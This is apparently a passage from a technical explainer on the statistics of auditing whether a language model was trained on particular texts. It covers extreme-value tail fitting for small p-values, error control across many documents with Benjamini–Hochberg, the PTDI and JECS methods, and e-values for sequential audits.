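A test that ranks one score among *m* null scores (scores obtained without training on the text) cannot give a valid p-value below 1/(*m* + 1). With 10,000 null scores, the minimum is about 1 in 10,000, which is often not low enough. For example, an auditor who checks 1,000 documents against ten models and accepts a 1% chance of making even one false accusation needs a p-value of about one in a million for each check.

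Some software reports lower p-values because it leaves out the 1 that counts the real result. This understates p-values by about 1/*m* (Phipson and Smyth, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*). A p-value of zero also stays zero however many tests the auditor corrects for (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, *permApprox*, 2026).

The source of the null scores determines whether an auditor can lower the floor, which is the smallest p-value a test can produce. A test of a whole dataset gets null scores by shuffling texts between two sets, and two sets of 50 can be shuffled in about 10²⁹ ways, so lowering the floor takes only more computing time. In a test of a single text, each extra null score requires another comparable text that the model wasn't trained on, or another trained model. For a marked text drawn from *N* candidates, the floor is 1/*N*, and the owner can't change it after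 publication.

### Fitting one curve to all the scores

One remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the null scores and use the area under its tail as the p-value. Carlini and colleagues did this for canaries in *The Secret Sharer*. A canary's exposure depends on its rank among all candidates by log-perplexity (total negative log-probability in bits). If the canary has a lower log-perplexity than every candidate in a sample, the sample does not show how many of the remaining candidates have lower values. The researchers therefore fitted a skew-normal curve, a normal curve with adjustable asymmetry, to the sampled candidates' log-perplexities, and used the area under the curve below the canary's value to estimate the fraction of candidates with lower values.

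In one experiment they had scored all billion candidates, and the curve matched the histogram almost perfectly. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a million of the values found no significant difference (p > 0.1). This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million values, it rejects at the 10% level only if that gap exceeds about 0.0012, so it can miss very large relative errors in the tail.

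Suppose that 1 in 10,000 non-members is a boilerplate page with an extremely low loss, while the other losses follow a normal curve. The normal curve gives a probability of 3 in 10 million for a loss at least five standard deviations below the mean. The true probability is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 350 times higher, even though the gap between the distributions is only 0.0001. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) describes the general problem that rare tail events have little influence on a model fitted to the bulk of the data. The estimated p-values can also be too large, as they were when Peschel and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to the whole distribution of shuffled test statistics, and that error grew with sample size.

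For canaries, the fitted p-value can also fall below the smallest value the random draw allows. With a billion candidates, exposure cannot exceed about 30 bits, but the skew-normal estimate has no upper limit. Carlini and colleagues find this useful because it distinguishes a canary that narrowly ranks first from one that is far ahead. But an estimate of 40 bits would be wrong as a p-value, because the rank bound cannot go below one in a billion.

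### What extreme-value theory adds

Extreme-value theory describes the tail on its own, without assuming a shape for the rest of the distribution. It began with maxima. Divide the null scores into blocks of *n* and keep the highest score in each block. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one score is at most *x*, the highest of *n* independent scores is at most *x* with probability

$$F(x)^n \approx \exp\{-n\,[1-F(x)]\}$$

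so the distribution of the maximum depends only on the tail, 1 − *F*(*x*). *EAGLE* (2026) gives the classical result of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko: under mild conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of a large block follows the generalised extreme value distribution,

$$G(x) = \exp\!\left[-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

It describes maxima much as the normal distribution describes averages, but it has a shape parameter ξ that must be estimated from the data.

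Block maxima waste data. With 10,000 scores in blocks of 100, only 100 scores remain, and the second-highest score in one block may be higher than the maximum of another. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, describe the usual alternative, which keeps every score above a high threshold *u*. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the excess over the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution for a large class of distributions:

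$$\Pr[X-u>y \mid X>u] \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The formula follows from the one for maxima. Setting the two expressions for the maximum equal shows that the tail 1 − *F*(*x*) must be proportional to a linear function of *x* raised to the power −1/ξ. Dividing the tail probability at *u* + *y* by the tail probability at *u* gives the expression above. The scale σ has the same units as the score, and ξ is the same as before.

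- **A negative shape** means that the tail ends at a distance of σ/|ξ| above the threshold. The share of positive votes over windows has a bounded tail because it cannot exceed 1.
- **A shape of zero** gives an exponential tail, exp(−*y*/σ), in which each further σ reduces the probability by 63%. Normal and exponential distributions have this shape in the limit.
- **A positive shape** gives a heavy tail. If ξ is 0.5, doubling a large excess only divides its probability by four, and the variance is infinite.

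*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) names the corresponding distributions of maxima: Weibull for bounded tails, Gumbel for exponential tails and Fréchet for heavy tails.

### From null scores to a p-value

The auditor first makes high scores indicate membership, which for loss means reversing the sign, and then chooses a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the excesses include part of the bulk, where the Pareto formula does not apply, and if it is too high, too few scores remain to estimate ξ. Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, start with the 250 highest null values and drop the lowest ten at a time until a goodness-of-fit test no longer rejects the Pareto distribution. Peschel and colleagues start with the top quarter, or at least 250 values, and require three successive thresholds to pass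 the test. If none passes, they keep the ordinary p-value.

Maximum likelihood is the usual way to fit σ and ξ. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* also gives a method that needs only the mean *ȳ* and variance *s*² of the excesses. With the sign of ξ used here, it is

$$\hat\xi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\bar y^2}{s^2}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar y\left(1+\frac{\bar y^2}{s^2}\right)$$

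This is a useful check, because a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that the excesses have a heavy tail. But the formula can never return a shape parameter above 0.5, so it understates the heaviest tails and makes p-values too small.

If *k* of the *m* null scores exceed the threshold and the suspect score exceeds it by *y*₀, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{m}\left(1+\frac{\hat\xi y_0}{\hat\sigma}\right)^{-1/\hat\xi}$$

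Suppose an auditor has 10,000 null scores and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, so 100 scores exceed it. The fitted scale is 1, and the suspect score is 10 above the threshold, higher than every null score.

| Fitted shape ξ | Estimated p-value |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 in 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Rank alone, no fit | 1 in 10,000 |

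The estimated p-value depends almost entirely on the shape ξ, and 100 excesses are barely enough to estimate it. With *k* excesses, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*k*. If the estimate is 0.2, the standard error is 0.12, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. The data are then compatible with a shape of zero and with every positive shape in the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 3,600 excesses, or 360,000 null scores with the threshold at the same percentile.

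The auditor should therefore report an interval for the p-value as well as the estimate. *EPEPT* (Knijnenburg, Lin and colleagues, 2011), a web service for such fits, provides a 95% interval by default. It can also resample the null values 500 times at full size and 500 times at a tenth of that size, and it treats the estimate as unstable if the two medians differ significantly. If the upper end of the interval is above 1 in 10,000, as it may well be in this example, the fit has established nothing stronger than the rank did.

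### Shuffled statistics

Knijnenburg and colleagues developed the method for permutation tests in genetics, where the null values are test statistics from shuffled data. They use the fit only if fewer than ten shuffled values reach the real one, since counting is reliable otherwise. To measure the savings, they drew null values from known distributions and recorded how many they needed for a reasonable estimate:

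| True p-value | Counting | Fit, normal | Fit, exponential | Fit, log-normal | Fit, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 840 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 36,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 260,000 | 62,000 | 30,000 | 21,000 | 1,300 |
| 1 in a million | over 1 million | 560,000 | 230,000 | 33,000 | 1,500 |

"Reasonable" is a loose standard here, because when the true p-value is one in a million, the middle half of the estimates can be off by a factor of four in either direction. The fit also saves the fewest shuffles when the tail is normal, and the average score of a large set of texts usually has a nearly normal distribution under shuffling. Even with the fit, an auditor would need more than half a million shuffles to estimate a p-value of one in a million.

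The fitted tail can also give a p-value of exactly zero when the statistic is nearly normal. In theory the shape for such a statistic is zero, but the fits to normal samples gave shapes between −0.23 and −0.01. A tail with a negative shape ends at a finite value, and any suspect value beyond it gets a p-value of zero. When Peschel and colleagues applied the 2009 method to t-tests with 50 values per group and 1,000 shuffles, nearly half of the p-values were zero.

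Peschel and colleagues prevent p-values of zero by forcing the fitted tail to extend past the observed value by a safety margin. In a study of gut bacteria in infants, 1,000 shuffles with this constrained fit took a few seconds and identified 10 of the 11 bacterial genera that were significant after 10 million shuffles, which took 283 minutes. The constraint guarantees that the p-value is positive, but not that it is correct. Its size depends partly on the margin, whose settings they chose by simulation. In a study of gene activity, the software had to raise one of these settings from 0.25 to 29.75 to keep the computer from rounding the smallest p-values to zero.

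An auditor who has saved the score of every text can usually avoid the problem by running a million shuffles, because none requires querying the model again. *Fast Approximation of Small p-values in Permutation Tests by Partitioning the Permutations* (2016) also lists several ways to compute tiny permutation p-values with less work, including an algorithm for very rare shuffles. A true permutation p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of possible arrangements. The earlier example with eight pairs had 256 sign patterns, so a fitted p-value of one in a million would be meaningless.

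### Why the fitted value is not a guarantee

The rank bound holds for any distribution of scores as long as the texts are exchangeable, but the Pareto estimate needs further assumptions. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) describes an alarm threshold set with such an estimate, for monitoring a physical system, as a fitted operating point, "not a certified false-alarm guarantee". It says validation must cover threshold selection, dependence, model fit, parameter uncertainty and distribution shift.

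Treating passages from the same article as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is, as in a t-test. If high scores come in groups of five related passages, 100 excesses carry roughly as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error of ξ rises from 0.12 to 0.27.

Distribution shift matters more in the tail than near the middle. Suppose the model has trained on neither the suspect texts nor the comparison texts, and both cross the threshold equally often, but the excesses have a scale of 1.5 for the suspect texts and 1 for the comparison texts. If the shape is zero, the true probability of an excess of at least 10 is 28 times the estimate from the comparison texts. Fitting the tail also cannot make other texts' scores a substitute for models trained without the suspect text.

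Standard diagnostics provide little evidence about how well the model fits beyond the data. A goodness-of-fit test uses only the observed excesses, most of which lie just above the threshold. A Q-Q plot, which compares the sorted observations with the values the model predicts for them, can mislead at the highest points. The largest of *n* exponential values is on average about 0.58 scale units above the level that a single value exceeds with probability 1/*n*. If the plot uses that level as the predicted maximum, even a correct model will tend to look as if it underestimates the maximum.

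An auditor with 10,000 null scores can test extrapolation on a smaller scale. The auditor fits the tail to 1,000 of the scores, computes the level that 1 in 10,000 should exceed, and counts how many of the other 9,000 exceed it. Repeating this with different subsets shows whether the fit can extrapolate by a factor of ten, but not whether it can extrapolate by a factor of a thousand.

### Betting against the extrapolation

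de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, propose a check that looks only at the most extreme observations. They developed it for a competition in which teams saw four simulations of 165 years of rainfall and had to estimate how often three extreme events occurred in 50 simulations. Two of the events did not occur at all in the four, and the third occurred once.

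The check is a betting game. It takes the *K* largest observations in increasing order and compares each one, *Y*, with the corresponding value *Ỹ* from a sample that the fitted model generated. Before each comparison, a gambler who has seen the earlier ones bets on whether the model's value will be too high or too low. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

$$1+\left(\gamma-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(\tilde Y-Y)$$

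where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the direction and size of the bet. If the model's next value is right on average, no strategy can expect to gain, which makes the wealth a *martingale*. As long as the wealth cannot become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is then at most 1/20. A model that consistently overestimates or underestimates the largest observations lets the gambler get rich.

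De Vilmarest and Wintenberger chose the threshold that left the gambler with the least wealth, and won the competition. For one event they disregarded the game because the Q-Q plots looked wrong, and set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile. They estimated 0.12 occurrences per simulation, but the true figure was 0.24. Following the game would have given an estimate of 0.22 or 0.26.

This is encouraging, but the method chooses a threshold and does not prove that the extrapolation is correct. They used only three rounds, and the results changed considerably with five. By their formula, a gambler facing a constant error of 0.5 would need 14 rounds to reject the model at the 5% level. They acknowledge that the method lacks rigorous guarantees. For a membership test, the auditor would also have to run the game on null scores alone and fix the threshold before looking at the suspect score.

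### Extreme-value methods in membership tests

Extreme-value methods are well established for detecting anomalies. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes how they classify a point as anomalous if it lies in a region to which the fitted tail assigns a very low probability. A membership test has the same form, but no published study seems to have fitted a Pareto tail to language-model membership scores and measured the resulting false positive rate.

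Chen and colleagues use extreme-value theory to describe the token losses of fine-tuned models. They use the theory to justify their sign votes over short windows, but they do not calculate p-values from it.

*PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) estimates tail probabilities for a related problem, in which the tester has the training data and wants to know whether a generative model's output is suspiciously close to it. It fits an extreme-value curve to the distances between each training example and its nearest neighbour in the training set, then uses the curve to estimate how unlikely it is for a generated image or genome to lie as close to a training example as it does. On held-out data, the curves were accurate within the range used for fitting. Below that range, some deviated at the smallest probabilities, most of all for celebrity photographs and human genomes, although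 there were few observations there to judge by.

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) uses a formula for the tail instead of fitting one to data. The method compares the suspect text with many others, gets a p-value *pᵢ* from each comparison, and averages the transformed values tan[(½ − *pᵢ*)π]. If each *pᵢ* is uniform under the null hypothesis, each transformed value follows a Cauchy distribution. The far tail of their average is then approximately Cauchy, even under many kinds of dependence among the p-values, so the threshold for a false positive rate α is about 1/(πα).

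Whether the average reaches such a threshold depends on one or a few tiny p-values. With 1,000 comparisons and α at one in a million, a single comparison would need a p-value of about one in a billion to reach the threshold on its own. The formula therefore requires individual p-values that are accurate even further into the tail than the combined p-value. The paper treats the Cauchy null distribution as an idealisation.

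In the most relevant measurement for membership scores, Jebreel and Sánchez found excess false positives when they took LiRA's thresholds from reference models. Differences between the models caused this error, and fitting a Pareto tail would not have removed them.

### Higher criticism: a few extreme scores among many

An auditor with many suspect texts may not need a tiny p-value for any one of them. If a model memorised 3 of 1,000 articles, the question is whether the set contains more small p-values than chance would produce. *Higher criticism*, which David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of the statistician John Tukey, answers it by checking many cut-offs at once. With the *n* p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

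$$HC = \max_{i}\ \frac{i - n\,p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{n\,p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

where *i* usually runs over the smaller half of the p-values. At the cut-off *p*₍ᵢ₎, the numerator is the observed number of p-values minus the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number if the p-values are independent. The auditor does not need to know in advance how many texts the model memorised or how strongly.

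Suppose the three memorised articles score higher than all 10,000 comparison texts, so each has a p-value of about 0.0001. Among 1,000 articles, the expected number of p-values that small is 0.1, and the statistic is at least (3 − 0.1)/√0.1, or 9.2. The normal approximation is useless for such a small expected count, and would give a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰. If the 1,000 p-values were independent, the probability of three or more at this cut-off would be about 1 in 6,500, but they are not independent because they all use the same comparison texts. The exact probability that the three highest of 11,000 exchangeable texts all fall in the suspect set is about 1 in 1,300.

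The auditor should therefore repeatedly shuffle the texts between the suspect and comparison sets, recompute all the p-values and the statistic after each shuffle, and use the permutation formula. This also accounts for the search over many cut-offs and requires no assumption about the tail.

If scores are normally distributed, higher criticism detects a mixture of members and non-members in very large samples almost whenever any test could. Applied to 1,000 texts, this large-sample result roughly implies that 3 members are detectable if they score about 2.2 standard deviations above non-members, and 30 members if they score about 0.3 above. If many more of the texts are members, comparing averages works about as well. Training on a text once usually shifts its score by much less than two standard deviations, so higher criticism is mainly useful for detecting a few texts that the model was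 trained on repeatedly.

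## Error control when many documents or models are tested

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 suspect documents are members, and an auditor tests each one at a false positive rate of 1%. With a power of 14.6%, the average that sign votes over short windows reached on fine-tuned models, the test flags about 15 members and 99 non-members. Only 13% of the accusations are right. If π is the share of members among the suspect documents, the share of correct accusations is

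$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{power}}{\pi\cdot\text{power}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false positive rate}}$$

If half the documents were members, 94% of the same test's accusations would be right. If only 1% were members, a test's power would have to be 891 times its false positive rate for 90% of its accusations to be right, for instance 8.9% power at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Even an excellent test can fall short of that 90%. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a million candidates, 1,000 of them members, in which a test with 80% power and a false positive rate of 0.1% makes 800 correct accusations and 999 false ones.

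### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The auditor usually doesn't know π, so statisticians have developed procedures that limit errors without it. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false accusation in the whole audit. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false accusations among all accusations, counted as zero if there are none. If no document is a member, every accusation is false and the two rates are equal. An auditor using a procedure that limits the false discovery rate to 10% therefore accuses a completely innocent developer at most 10% of the time.

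The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate to α by flagging a document only if its p-value is at most α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. Each non-member then has at most an α/*m* chance of being flagged. The chance of flagging at least one non-member is at most the sum of these chances, and so at most α, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

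$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m}$$

and flags the *k* documents with the smallest p-values. Here are both procedures at the 5% level, with ten invented p-values:

| Rank *k* | p-value | *kα/m* | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | flag | flag |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | flag | flag |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | | flag |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | | flag |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | | flag |
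| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | | |
| 7 | 0.150 | 0.035 | | |
| 8 | 0.320 | 0.040 | | |
| 9 | 0.560 | 0.045 | | |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.050 | | |

Without correction, the auditor would flag six documents. Benjamini–Hochberg flags five. The fourth document's p-value is above its own limit, but the document is still flagged because the fifth p-value is within its limit. The procedure allows all five because ten non-members would produce, on average, at most 0.24 p-values of 0.024 or less, which is below 5% of the five documents flagged (0.25).

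The false discovery rate is an average over audits, so a particular list of flagged documents can contain a higher share of errors than the target. The rate also applies to the list as a whole, not to each document. Documents that barely made the list are wrongly flagged more often than those at the top, which matters if a court examines them one at a time.

### Conformal p-values

Both procedures need a valid p-value for every document. A *conformal p-value* ranks a document's score among the scores of *n* known non-members, the calibration set:

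$$p_j = \frac{1+\text{number of calibration texts that look at least as much like members as text } j}{n+1}$$

If a suspect non-member is exchangeable with the calibration texts, this p-value is valid for any score. But it can't be below 1/(*n* + 1), so Benjamini–Hochberg flags either at least *m*/(α(*n* + 1)) documents or none. With 10,000 suspect documents, 999 calibration texts and a 10% target, that minimum is 100. Only 100 documents are members in the opening example, so the audit would almost certainly flag no documents.

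Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent. If the set happens to contain few texts with extreme scores, every suspect document gets a p-value that is too low. With 999 calibration texts and a cut-off of 0.01, the actual false positive rate averages 1% over possible calibration sets, but in 5% of audits it falls below about 0.5% or above about 1.7%.

Benjamini–Hochberg still works despite the dependence between p-values because the dependence is positive: a high p-value for one non-member makes high p-values for the others more likely. Liu and colleagues rely on a 2001 proof by Benjamini and Yekutieli that the procedure works under a form of positive dependence, and on later work showing that conformal p-values have this form. Some audits produce many false accusations and others few, but the expected share of accusations that are false stays within the target. In tests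 on arXiv papers, the average share stayed within the target even with a tenth as many calibration texts as suspect texts, and a larger calibration set made the share vary less from audit to audit.

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) regard the dependence as a serious obstacle and adjust the p-values to correct for it. But their method for image classifiers takes the calibration scores from substitute models that the auditor trains, while the suspect scores come from the model under test. The ranks are valid only if the substitutes behave like that model, and thresholds from reference models have already proved unreliable for LiRA.

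### Identifying training texts with a limited error rate

Liu and colleagues' method, Provable Training Data Identification (PTDI), combines conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With a target of α, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below (1 − π)α, where π is the share of texts that are members, because only non-members can be falsely accused. If half the texts are members, a 10% target gives a rate of at most 5%, which is stricter than the auditor asked for and reduces power. To recover that power, PTDI multiplies every p-value by an estimate of the share of non-members before running the procedure.

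An auditor can estimate the share of non-members from the p-values close to 1. Non-members' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members rarely have p-values near 1. Suppose 60 of 1,000 suspect texts have p-values above 0.9. If none were members, the auditor would expect 100, so about 60% of the texts are probably non-members. The statistician John Storey's standard estimator uses this idea. It overstates the share of non-members if some members' p-values are above the cut-off.

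PTDI reduces this error by giving more weight to p-values closer to 1. It averages the weight

$$\left(\frac{1}{b}+1\right)p^{1/b}$$

over all suspect texts, which estimates the height of the distribution at 1. A smaller *b* concentrates on a narrower region but makes the estimate noisier. The method computes the average for two values of *b* and extrapolates to zero. If *b* gives 0.64 and 2*b* gives 0.68, for example, the estimated share of non-members is 0.60.

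In tests of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, on arXiv papers, the estimated share of members was off by at most 5.5 percentage points on average with the Min-K% score. With the zlib score, it was off by 21 points on average when 90% of the texts were members. Individual estimates varied more, and when 10% of the texts were members, the typical error was about 13 points for every score, which is larger than the share itself. Overestimating the share of members weakens the guarantee. If half the texts are members and the estimate is 60%, the actual error rate can reach 12.5% when the target is 10%. The proof of error control applies only in the limit of many suspect texts.

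An auditor who also has known members can instead estimate the share of suspect texts that are members by comparing average losses. If known non-members have an average loss of 3.0, known members 2.8 and the suspect texts 2.9, about half the suspect texts are members.

PTDI's rate of false accusations stayed close to its targets in the experiments. On WikiMIA with Pythia-1.4B and a 5% target, 4.94% of its accusations were false on average. The rate reached 13.11% for an earlier method from *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That method compares each text with synthetic variants and requires the differences to be symmetric around zero for non-members, which is hard to achieve.

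PTDI's power was low at strict targets. The table shows the share of WikiMIA members found with Min-K%, for the model on which PTDI did best of the three compared:

| Target false discovery rate | Benjamini–Hochberg alone | With Storey's estimate | PTDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 19.7% | 28.7% |
| 30% | 20.8% | 42.8% | 53.3% |

For the other two models, PTDI found only 3.8% and 2.5% of members at the 10% target, partly because the calibration set is small. With 398 calibration texts and 858 suspect texts, Benjamini–Hochberg alone flags either no texts or at least 22 at that target.

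The paper also highlights a much higher power of 86% on GPT-NeoX-20B at a target of 50%. But only 46% of the suspect texts in that test were non-members, so accusing every text would have met the target with a power of 100%.

The experiments also do not show that the error control would hold in a real audit. The calibration texts and the suspect non-members were random halves of the same set of non-members, so they were exchangeable by design. An auditor checking old articles needs to know how often the method would flag an old article that the model had never seen. WikiMIA cannot be used to measure this rate because its non-members are all recent.

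### Cleaning a benchmark for several models

A benchmark maker may want the opposite guarantee, a list of questions that are safe to keep. Keeping a contaminated question is then a worse mistake than discarding a clean one. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) addresses this problem for several models at once, because a fair comparison requires giving every model the same questions. The null hypothesis for each question is that at least one of the models trained on it. The method limits the expected share of contaminated questions in the cleaned benchmark.

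The p-value for one model ranks a question among texts known to be members, and a low value means the question looks less like a member than almost all of them. Cleaning the benchmark separately for each model and combining the lists can leave far more contamination than the target allows. In a simulation with four models and a 10% target, 76% of the questions on at least one list were contaminated, as were 37% of the questions on all four. The 10% limit applies to each list as a whole and counts only questions that the list's own model trained on. Fewer questions appear on all four lists, but they can include mistakes about any of the four models, so the contaminated share can be well above 10%.

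A valid alternative is to use the highest of a question's p-values. If some model trained on the question, the highest p-value is at least as large as that model's, so it is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. But this test can be extremely conservative. If eight models all trained on a question and their p-values are independent, all eight are 0.05 or lower only about four times in 100 billion.

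The proposed method, Joint Envelope Conformal Selection (JECS), corrects for this excess caution. It looks at the questions whose highest p-value is above a cut-off, most of which should be contaminated. From their distribution, it estimates how many contaminated questions fall below the cut-off. This is safe if contaminated questions become steadily rarer as the highest p-value approaches zero. JECS then rescales the values and applies a version of Benjamini–Hochberg. In the simulation, 3.8% of the questions it kept were contaminated. On arXiv texts with Pythia-6.9B and a 10% target, JECS kept 44.7% of the clean texts, while using the highest p-value without rescaling kept 9.4%.

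Even JECS discarded more than half of the clean texts, so a question's absence from the cleaned benchmark is not evidence that any model trained on it. Similarly, a text's absence from PTDI's list is not evidence that the text is clean, and a question can easily be on neither list.

JECS also needs calibration texts that every model trained on. These are hard to find for closed models, and the obvious candidates, such as famous passages, probably occur many times in the training data.

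### When the calibration texts are different

None of these procedures can correct invalid p-values, so a distribution shift affects them all. In one result, Min-K% separated older from newer Wikipedia texts with an AUC of 0.7, although Pythia had trained on neither set. If an auditor calibrated on the newer texts and tested 10,000 of the older ones, and the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, the actual false positive rate would be 5.7% at a nominal 1% and 0.15% at a nominal 0.01%.

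With a large enough calibration set, Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% target flags about 75 of the 10,000 texts, all of them falsely. Adding an estimate of the share of members makes the result much worse. Only 2.1% of the p-values are above 0.9, instead of 10%, so Storey's method estimates the share of members at nearly 80% when it is actually zero. When the p-values are scaled using this estimate, the procedure flags about half of the texts.

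A shift in the other direction reduces power but does not cause excess false accusations. Benchmark cleaning can go wrong when the models have memorised the calibration texts unusually well. A question that appeared once in the training data looks like a non-member when compared with a passage that appeared a thousand times, so JECS may keep the question.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the sets can invalidate PTDI's guarantee. They suggest weighting the calibration texts to resemble the suspect texts, but the auditor would then have to estimate the weights correctly. Random marks avoid this problem. If an owner draws a separate mark for every document, the p-values are valid and independent, so Benjamini–Hochberg applies without further assumptions. However, each document needs many unused marks for its p-value to be low enough.

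### Combining p-values that depend on each other

An auditor may also have several p-values for one claim, for example from different scores, prompts or versions of a model. *Fisher's method* combines *k* of them into

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform under the null hypothesis, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. Several moderately low p-values can then add up to strong evidence.

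Fisher's method produces too many false positives if the p-values repeat the same evidence. If ten nearly identical scores each give a p-value of 0.05, the method combines them into a p-value of 0.000007, although the ten scores contain no more information than one. With ten identical p-values, its actual false positive rate is 21% at a nominal 5% and 10% at a nominal 0.1%. Real scores are not identical, but most are computed from the same token probabilities. Results for different models can also be dependent. Dataset inference wrongly identified MMLU as training data for three sizes of OLMo 2, probably because of one flawed comparison set, so the agreement between the models added almost no evidence.

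The Cauchy combination, which the pairwise likelihood-ratio method uses, averages transformed p-values, so it handles identical p-values correctly: ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.05. It is also exact when the p-values are independent and uniform. Between these extremes of dependence, it is an approximation that works best for small p-values. A drawback is that p-values near 1 transform to large negative numbers, so a p-value of 0.999 completely cancels one of 0.001.

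*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* measured the false positive rate of this combination on classifiers for three image datasets. The p-values for an image were dependent because every comparison with a non-member used that image's own score. The actual false positive rate stayed below the nominal rate on all three datasets, and the gap widened at very low rates. The non-members were a random half of each dataset, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. The paper also measured power on decision-tree models and small neural networks for purchase records, but tested no language models.

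Most of the method's gain in power came from comparing each image with non-members, rather than from how it combined the comparisons. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LiRA found 7.6% of members at a threshold with no observed false positives. Adding the comparisons and counting wins raised this to 12.8%, and replacing the count with the Cauchy combination raised it to 13.2%.

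### Audits that continue as queries accumulate

An auditor who pays for each query may want to check the evidence after every batch and stop once it is strong enough, but stopping this way makes ordinary p-values invalid. A two-sided test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 19% if the auditor checks it after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result. With no limit on the number of batches, the auditor will eventually get a significant result even if the developer didn't train on the data.

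*E-values* solve this problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The probability of an e-value of 20 or more is then at most 1/20 under the null hypothesis, because a higher probability would raise the expected value above 1.

An e-value can be the wealth *Wₜ* of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, as in the betting game for checking a fitted tail. The limit on the gambler's chances in that game is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which also allows bets that are unfavourable under the null hypothesis:

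$$\Pr[\,W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\,] \le \alpha$$

This covers every moment of the game at once, so the auditor can check after each query and stop at any time.

Suppose an owner wrote two versions of each document and tossed a coin to decide which one to publish. The auditor stakes 20% of the current wealth on the model having a lower loss on the published version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so on average the wealth stays the same if the model never saw the documents. An audit might go like this:

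| Pairs tested | Wins | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 31 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 62 | 17 |
| 110 | 69 | 31 |

The wealth passes 20 between the 100th and 110th pair, and the auditor can then stop and report training at the 5% level. A test that allows early stopping is less sensitive than one with a fixed sample size. After 100 pairs with 62 wins, the wealth of 17 corresponds to a p-value of 1/17, or about 0.06, whereas a single sign test planned for exactly 100 pairs would have given 0.01.

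The auditor can change the stake during the audit, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results. A second auditor can continue from the first one's wealth with new pairs. But discarding a losing game and starting again with one unit is invalid, because it amounts to running several tests and reporting only the best.

E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if they are dependent, because each has an expected value of at most 1 and so does their average. With *m* documents and a target false discovery rate of α, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values flags the *k* documents with the largest e-values if each is at least *m*/(*k*α). It limits the false discovery rate under any dependence, but the threshold is high. With 1,000 documents and a 10% target, flagging ten requires an e-value of at least 1,000 for each. PTDI, JECS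 and the pairwise method all use p-values, so their error guarantees don't hold if an auditor applies them repeatedly while collecting data.

### Selective reporting

No correction for multiple testing works if it leaves out some of the tests the auditor ran. An auditor who tries 20 independent scores at the 5% level and reports only the best has a 64% chance of accusing an innocent developer. Scores computed from the same token probabilities are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how much lower. Trying different prompts, thresholds, text lengths or subsets of the documents also raises the chance of a false accusation.

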